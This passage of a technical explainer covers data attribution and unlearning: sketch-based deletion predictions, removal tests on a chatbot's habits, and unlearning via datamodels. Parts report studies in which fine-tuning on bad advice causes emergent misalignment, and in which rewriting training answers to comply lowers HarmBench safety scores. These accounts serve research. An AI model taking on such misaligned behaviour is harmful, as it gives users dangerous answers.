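The failure probability applies to requests that someone chooses without knowing the random directions. *Forgetting by Rewriting* notes that a requester may study the published model before deciding what to delete. This doesn't affect Gunn's guarantee, because the published model comes from a run with all downweights at 0 and so carries no information about the directions. But someone who had seen many earlier predictions might be able to use the errors in them to identify a set on which the sketches do badly.

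### How many training runs it takes

The proof sets $s = \log_4(2/\varepsilon)$, $m = 8\ln(2s/\delta)$ and $k = 16m/\varepsilon^2$. Rounding $s$ and $m$ up to whole numbers gives the following figures.

| Error factor $\varepsilon$ | Failure probability $\delta$ | Order $s$ | Groups $m$ | Polynomial runs $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3 | 52 | 83,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 3 | 162 | 259,200 |
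| 0.025 | 0.01 | 4 | 54 | 1,382,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4 | 54 | 8,640,000 |

The precomputation in the second row is enough for a 99% chance that the answers to a million deletion requests, fixed in advance, all fall within the error bound. Covering many requests therefore adds little to the precomputation compared with making each answer more accurate.

These constants are somewhat wasteful. With the settings in the first row, the error formula gives a factor of about 0.066, so roughly 29,000 runs would be enough for 0.1. But each run is slower than ordinary training, because multiplying two polynomials of order 3 takes 10 complex multiplications, or about 40 real ones. For a model with a billion parameters, 83,200 sketches at four bytes per number would take up about two million gigabytes.

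An error factor of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ also allows errors larger than 10% of the change. In the two-step run, $\alpha(4\sqrt2)$ is 11.3, so the guarantee allows an error of 1.13 when the true change is −2.5. In general, $\alpha(4\sqrt d)$ is at least four times the size of the first-order predicted change, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the guaranteed limit on the error is at least 40% of that predicted change. Lowering the limit to 10% requires an error factor of at most 0.025, which means about 1.4 million runs.

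The limit can be much looser than this when many examples affect the output. If 1,000 examples have first-order effects of equal size and someone removes one of them, the allowed error at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is more than 12 times that example's effect. The guarantee is most useful for deletion sets that contain most of the examples affecting the output. The artist's pictures might be such a set if the disputed image closely resembles them and little else in the data. Actual errors may be well below the limit.

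For a small dataset, the same requests can be answered with less computation. With 1,000 examples, 1,000 forward passes, rather than tens of thousands of sketches, would give the exact first derivatives of every parameter, which is enough for a first-order prediction of any measurement. The advantage of sketching is that the number of runs in the theorem doesn't grow with the dataset, although $\alpha$ might. Sketching also captures higher orders, while the forward-pass method would need a separate calculation for each pair or triple of examples.

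### Testing stability on microgpt

The theorem doesn't establish whether real training is stable, so Gunn tested this on microgpt. Its data file contains about 32,000 names, but a training run uses at most 1,000 of them.

Gunn replaced the original program's ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, a smooth alternative. A Taylor series describes a function near one point, so it can't capture a corner farther away. Gunn also raised the small constant in Adam's denominator from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-3}$ and moved it inside the square root, which limits the root's slope to about 16.

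Ilyas and Engstrom made a similar change to Adam, but Gunn's constant is large. A constant one-tenth the size stopped Lee and colleagues' language models from learning arithmetic, so the settings that make microgpt stable might prevent other models from learning some skills.

The first experiment estimated the Frobenius norms of the coefficient tables up to order 100. A table of order 100 for 1,000 examples would have $10^{300}$ entries, but one polynomial run gives a rough estimate of the order-$r$ norm when the size of the coefficient of $z^r$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{N_r}$. Gunn repeated this for several random directions, measuring the loss on a different random training example each time.

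The norms fell faster than exponentially, apparently as $2^{-cr^{3/2}}$ for some constant $c$. If this pattern continues at all higher orders, $\alpha(B)$ is finite for every distance $B$, and using more sketches can make the error as small as desired.

But a finite $\alpha$ can still be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the norms were exactly $2^{-r^{3/2}}$. For 18 deletions, $4\sqrt{18}$ is about 17, and $\alpha(17)$ would be about 1,000. An error factor of 0.1 would then allow an error of about 100, far more than the loss of about 2.4 that Karpathy's version of microgpt reaches at the end of training. The bound could be much smaller or much larger, depending on the true constant.

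### Removing the names with an "x"

The other experiments again used the 18 names with an "x" and the loss on "max". Gunn compared predictions of different orders with the losses from training at downweights between 0 and 1.

The first comparison used exact Taylor approximations, which are easy to compute when the deletion set $D$ is known. Each member of $D$ gets the downweight $z$, every other example gets 0, and a single training run on polynomials gives the approximations. The first-order approximation was not accurate enough, but higher-order ones were. This shows that a few higher-order terms can describe the effect of removing a group of related examples, but it doesn't test the sketches, because the computation uses $D$ from the start.

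The second comparison used 500 sketches and predictions of order 1, 2 and 3. The second- and third-order predictions were again better than the first-order one. The third-order sketches came closer to the true result than the exact third-order approximation, which Gunn attributes to chance.

The improvement wasn't guaranteed, because higher-order terms also add more noise. With 18 deletions and 500 sketches, the proof bounds the standard error at 0.38 times the table's norm at first order, 3.2 times at second order and 27 times at third order. The third-order term can help only if its table is very small, so the improvement is consistent with the rapid decay found in the first experiment.

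Gunn calls these tests minimal and a proof of concept. The removal test covers one deletion set and one measurement. It uses less than 1% of the 83,200 sketches in the earlier calculation and takes a plain average instead of the median of group averages.

The tests also don't show that prediction is faster than retraining. A prediction with 83,200 sketches requires 83,200 evaluations of the measurement on polynomials, while retraining microgpt takes only 1,000 steps. The method could save time only for models with much longer training runs.

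### Stability in larger models

Gunn didn't measure how the coefficient tables grow with the number of examples or parameters. The number of sketches in the theorem doesn't depend on either, but the guarantee would be of little use if $\alpha$ grew quickly with the size of the model or dataset.

Other training runs give some reason for concern. In Lee and colleagues' full run of an 86-million-parameter model, the largest finite derivative was $5.5\times10^{30}$. If that figure is accurate, $\alpha(4)$ is at least $2.2\times10^{31}$, and the guarantee is of no use even for removing one block of text. Forward differentiation wouldn't avoid the problem, because it computes the same derivatives in a different order. Deng and colleagues found that first-order errors grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, and higher-order terms would have to account for most of that growth.

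Small derivatives don't guarantee an accurate prediction either. In the earlier example with minima at −1 and 1, removing one training example changed the result by 2, although the first derivative was almost zero by step 15. The second-order and third-order terms are also tiny, so a third-order prediction would miss the change. Terms of much higher order would have to account for it, so $\alpha$ is large at the relevant distance. Kwok and colleagues' experiments suggest that this may happen in real networks too.

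There is also some indirect evidence for Taylor approximations. In a 2026 talk, *How far does Taylor's Theorem take us in deep learning?*, Kakade reported that linear approximations of language models tracked the true loss over a "meaningful window" of pretraining, even late in the run. However, these approximations describe changes in the parameters from some point in training, whereas stability concerns changes in the data weights, whose effects accumulate over the whole run.

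Testing a larger model directly would take much less compute than running the full method. Gunn's estimates of the coefficient norms needed only a few polynomial runs, so researchers could repeat them for models of increasing size before computing thousands of sketches.

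## What have removal tests and applications shown in practice?

If attribution scores are right, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining should change a model's behavior more than removing the same number at random. This test takes far fewer training runs than the LDS, and it tests the kind of targeted deletion a developer might make.

### Filtering out a chatbot's habits

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven habits from a chatbot, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They started with a checkpoint of the open language model OLMo 3 7B from before supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the OLMo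 developers' data.

They ranked the examples for each habit in four ways:

- influence functions with EK-FAC
- a probe, which is a linear classifier that recognizes the habit from the model's internal activations
- the similarity between the shift in activations that fine-tuning caused on an example and the shift it caused on questions that bring out the habit
- a judge, the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which read every example and scored it

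They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples and retrained. For most habits, no ranking did better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a variation of "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it any less. Filtering clearly reduced only one habit, refusal.

Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, though the habits of using bold text and validating feelings were weaker. It didn't increase refusal. When Rosser and Lee added to the coding data the 25% of examples ranked highest for refusal, refusal came back, which is good evidence that refusal depends on identifiable examples.

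To check that their methods could work, they built a test in which they knew what caused the bad behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of removal | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
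|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. The judge did best, although it uses only the text and no information about what the model learned from it. A method can do well on this test by recognizing a distinct kind of text, which is easier than finding the causes of a behavior that may have many sources.

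In the comments, one reader considered the title misleading, and the researchers agreed that their results don't apply to filtering pretraining data. Another questioned the experiment in which Rosser and Lee removed bold formatting from training examples but the model used bold no less. This reader's quick replication suggested that removing bold from the right examples does reduce its use, and that the original experiment had changed only the coding data. The starting model already used bold in 69% of its answers in the replication, compared with 29% in the original. The reader thought different test questions might explain the gap and warned that the replication could contain subtle mistakes. If the replication is right, fine-tuning taught the model less about bold text than the study assumed, so filtering had less to remove.

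### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether high-scoring examples are useless for changing a model or removal is the wrong way to use them. Their main target was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four language models with one to seven billion parameters, and selected the top 2.5% and bottom 2.5% of examples. They removed these examples ($w = 1$), doubled their weight ($w = -1$), or kept the questions and replaced the answers. Every run used the same data order.

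Removing or doubling the examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't help. But rewriting the answers to decline to respond made the model abstain more, and rewriting them to attempt a response made it abstain less. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests in one of the models, OLMo 2 7B. The table gives its safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

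| Change to the selected examples | Highest scores | Lowest scores | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Answers rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

The effects in the first two rows are no larger than the variation from changing random examples. In the last row, the effect is large, and larger for the selected examples than for random ones. But on another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346, almost as far as rewriting the highest-scoring ones did (0.334). Rewriting answers to refuse also worsened the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

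Rewriting an example doesn't test a prediction of $f(1_D)$, because the rewritten example is new training data with a new gradient. Its effect is weak evidence of how much the original example mattered, a distinction Luo and colleagues also make. Their results show that influence scores can find questions where a different answer would change the model. This helps a developer who wants to fix a behavior, but not someone like the artist, who wants to know what the original data did.

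### Tests where removal beat chance

Removal has worked better in other experiments with the same kind of scores. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They retrained with 12 seeds for each experiment, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

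The rise to 55% is surprising because all the examples are bad advice. Training on the lowest-scoring examples alone produces a misaligned model, though a less misaligned one. But the same examples seem to reduce misalignment when they are mixed with other bad advice. Whether such an example raises or lowers the rate therefore depends on the other training data, and a single score cannot represent that dependence.

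The scores were less useful for other models. Their rank correlation was 0.75 to 0.85 between two seeds of the same model, but it was sometimes negative between different models. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally changed its behavior less than filtering with its own.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested removal in five language models with 67 million parameters, trained from scratch on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, including the agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its subject when another noun stands between them, as in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". They used hand-written filters to set aside the sentences that directly contain a phenomenon. From the rest, they took the 60,000 with the highest normalized EK-FAC scores, about 2.5% of the data. For the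 reflexives, these included simpler sentences such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves."

They retrained each model without these sentences, using the same starting parameters and the same order for the remaining data. Then they measured how often it preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For every phenomenon and every model, accuracy fell more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points.

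This is the clearest success among these removal tests, but the largest drops generally came from phenomena that the models had hardly learned, where removal may only have shifted their biases about the templates used to generate the test sentences. Dai and colleagues also didn't check whether the scores predicted the size of each drop. The experiment took 270 trained models and about 5,700 GPU hours, so few researchers could repeat it at a larger scale.

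Removing the cause of a behavior can have a large effect when experimenters planted that cause themselves. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own answers, and gave extra reward to answers that contained a made-up word. Retraining without those answers reduced the planted behavior by 0.15 to 0.35 in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers changed nothing. This shows only that the behavior had a removable cause, because the experimenters already knew which answers to remove.

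### Whether high-scoring data contain the relevant property

People who inspect the highest-scoring examples usually expect them to be related to the output. To test this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, first established which data had taught the model. They split a pretraining corpus into sentences with and without a certain property, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. They kept the test items that only the first model got right and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each item had the property.

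The scores compared a sentence's influence on the correct version of a test item with its influence on an incorrect version. For the models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, the best influence method had these success rates:

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
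| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, such as Paris being the capital of France | at most 35% |

Simple word matching scored 100% on reflexives, better than influence functions, and did as well as them on question word order. It did worse on everything else.

Many of the other sentences were still related to the test item. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn which pronoun fits. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues think their way of normalizing scores favored very short sentences, where one name makes up much of the text.

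A low share doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because the model may also have learned from sentences without the property. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, removing 60,000 indirect sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 random sentences that contained the phenomenon directly. Models seem to learn facts in particular from many sources. The Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its data right. After the researchers filtered out the sentences that mentioned both names, and many that mentioned one, the retrained model lost only 261 of these facts.

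### Explaining the weak results

Poor scores explain some of the weak results but can't explain all of them. EK-FAC did little better than chance in Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice, where other methods made better choices. However, the judge found nearly all the harmful examples in that test and still failed on most of the chatbot's habits, while EK-FAC succeeded in the experiments on career advice and grammar.

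Redundant data is a likely cause of the result in the career advice experiment. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice made the model as misaligned as training on all of it. Removing 20% still leaves 16 times that amount, so even a perfect ranking might not reduce the misalignment much.

The chatbot's habits probably didn't come from any small part of the fine-tuning data. A habit that appears after training on coding problems alone doesn't depend on a few conversations about feelings or politics. Rosser and Lee suggest that the starting checkpoint already had the habits as part of an assistant-like character, and that almost any fine-tuning data could bring that character out. Removing fine-tuning examples can't undo the checkpoint's earlier training, which included Tulu 3, a collection the developers also used to build their fine-tuning data.

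Two further checks support this explanation. When the researchers made the starting checkpoint begin its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, most of its habits moved closer to those of the fine-tuned model, and for some the gap disappeared. The new opening didn't increase refusal, which fits the explanation because refusal was the habit that filtering could reduce. The researchers also repeated the removal of two habits, starting from a checkpoint that hadn't been trained on the assistant-like data. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but the effect was still smaller than they had expected, so earlier training is probably only part of the explanation. Examples throughout the fine-tuning set may also have each contributed a little to the habits, but the experiments don't distinguish this from redundancy.

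An attribution method can be accurate even when removing the examples it selects has little effect. If removing any 10% of the data would barely change a behavior, an accurate method should predict a small change for every such set. None of these removal tests compared the predicted size of a change with the actual size, so they show that filtering often fails but not whether the scores could have predicted the failure.

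### Unlearning by matching predictions

Many unlearning methods that edit a trained model raise the loss on the deleted examples and try to preserve performance on the rest. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, point out that these methods have no target value for the loss. A model retrained without a picture may still classify it correctly because it learned from similar pictures. In that case, raising the loss on the picture would move the edited model away from the retrained one.

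Their method uses datamodels to supply the missing targets:

1. Fit the datamodels before any request arrives.
2. When someone names a deletion set $D$, predict the retrained model's outputs on the deleted examples and on a sample of the others. Each prediction is the existing output minus the coefficients of the deleted examples, or $f(0) - \beta\cdot 1_D$.
3. Fine-tune the existing model until its outputs match the predictions.

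The test compared about 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones by measuring the difference between their distributions of margins on each image. On CIFAR-10 and a 17-class subset of ImageNet, the method came close to full retraining, while earlier methods often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. In a related test, fine-tuning a model to match the outputs of real retrained models took less than 5% of the computation of retraining.

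These figures leave out the first step, which involved training up to 40,000 models on CIFAR-10. Each deletion request avoids at most one retraining, so training that many models would reduce total computation only after tens of thousands of requests. Using TRAK instead took a thousandth of the computation and gave worse results, though they were still better than those of earlier methods. Handling many requests is also a problem because each round of fine-tuning moves the model further from the one the datamodels describe.

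The predictions also had to include the effects of deleted examples on each other. An example's memorization score is its effect on the model's answer for that same example. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), this score is high for unusual or mislabeled examples, which a model would get wrong without training on them. Georgiev and colleagues found that memorization scores alone could predict the outputs after random deletions, but not after deletions of related examples.

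*Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) studied the use of influence functions to unlearn randomly chosen examples. It concluded that the final behavior has to match that of a retrained model, and that finding a direction that is relevant near the existing model isn't enough.

### Deletion and privacy

Correctly predicting a model's output after a deletion doesn't delete anything. The original model still exists, as do the coefficients or sketches used for the prediction, which may also contain information about the examples to be deleted, $D$. Predicting even one output with $f(0) - \beta\cdot 1_D$ requires keeping $f(0)$, which comes from a model trained on data that included $D$.

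Formal definitions of unlearning therefore apply to the whole model that the developer releases. A common one requires that for every set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model}\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model}\in O] + \delta,$$

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the error factor in Gunn's theorem.) With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, a kind of model that retraining produces 10% of the time must come out of unlearning between about 9% and 11% of the time. Someone who sees the unlearned model can then learn little more about the deleted data than they could from a retrained one.

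A small prediction error doesn't provide this guarantee. In the two-step run on the numbers 2 and 4, retraining without the 4 always gives exactly 1.0. An unlearning method that always gives 1.01 has an error of 0.01, but anyone who knows the procedure can tell its result from the retrained one every time, so the definition fails for every $\varepsilon$ and every $\delta$ below 1. Accuracy on a few chosen outputs guarantees even less, because the model might reveal the deleted data in response to some other question.

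Common tests of unlearning can mislead for similar reasons. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* notes that when deletions are random, low accuracy on the deleted examples is neither necessary nor sufficient for successful unlearning, since a retrained model may still get them right. Another common test, membership inference, checks whether an attacker can distinguish deleted examples from examples the model never saw. A model that answers at random passes this test perfectly, although it does not behave like a retrained model.

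Even exact retraining can expose the deleted data if someone has both versions of the model. A model that learned the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 has the value 4, and retraining it without the 10 gives 2. Anyone who sees both values and knows how many numbers there were can calculate the deleted one: $4\times4 - 3\times2 = 10$. This matters when the purpose of removal is privacy, as with a patient's records, but not when an artist only wants to know whether their pictures caused an image.

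### Choosing which robot demonstrations to collect

Derivatives can also help decide which data to collect next. Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GUILD*, apply MAGIC to robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. They consider a robot that will work in a place where collecting data is difficult, such as someone's home, while people can record demonstrations elsewhere. The method repeats these steps:

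1. A model that processes images and text proposes tasks that resemble the target task.
2. People record a few demonstrations of each proposed task, and the robot's control model trains on them.
3. MAGIC calculates how the loss on a small set of target demonstrations would respond to each training demonstration's weight. Averaging over the demonstrations of a task shows how helpful that task is.
4. People record more demonstrations of the most helpful task, and the calculation starts again from the new dataset. After several rounds, the first model sees the ranking and proposes more tasks.

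In simulation, the method matched or beat the best alternative on all three target tasks. On average, it also beat eight roboticists who planned their own data collection. With a real robot and four target tasks, its results were about 25% better on average than those from collecting the same number of demonstrations evenly across proposed tasks. When it could select only from existing demonstrations of 49 tasks, using the selected data worked better than using all the demonstrations.

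The researchers tested each real-robot policy in only 20 trials. If a policy succeeds half of the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so results for single tasks are uncertain. The researchers measured the value of the data by how well the robot imitated the target demonstrations, which isn't the same as completing the task. They didn't report how well the derivatives predicted the effect of each new batch.

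Still, a first-order method is better suited to this use than to predicting large deletions. Each batch is small, and the next derivatives are computed from the enlarged dataset, so the method only has to predict small changes to the existing model. Smaller batches make the predictions more reliable but require more training runs and backward passes.
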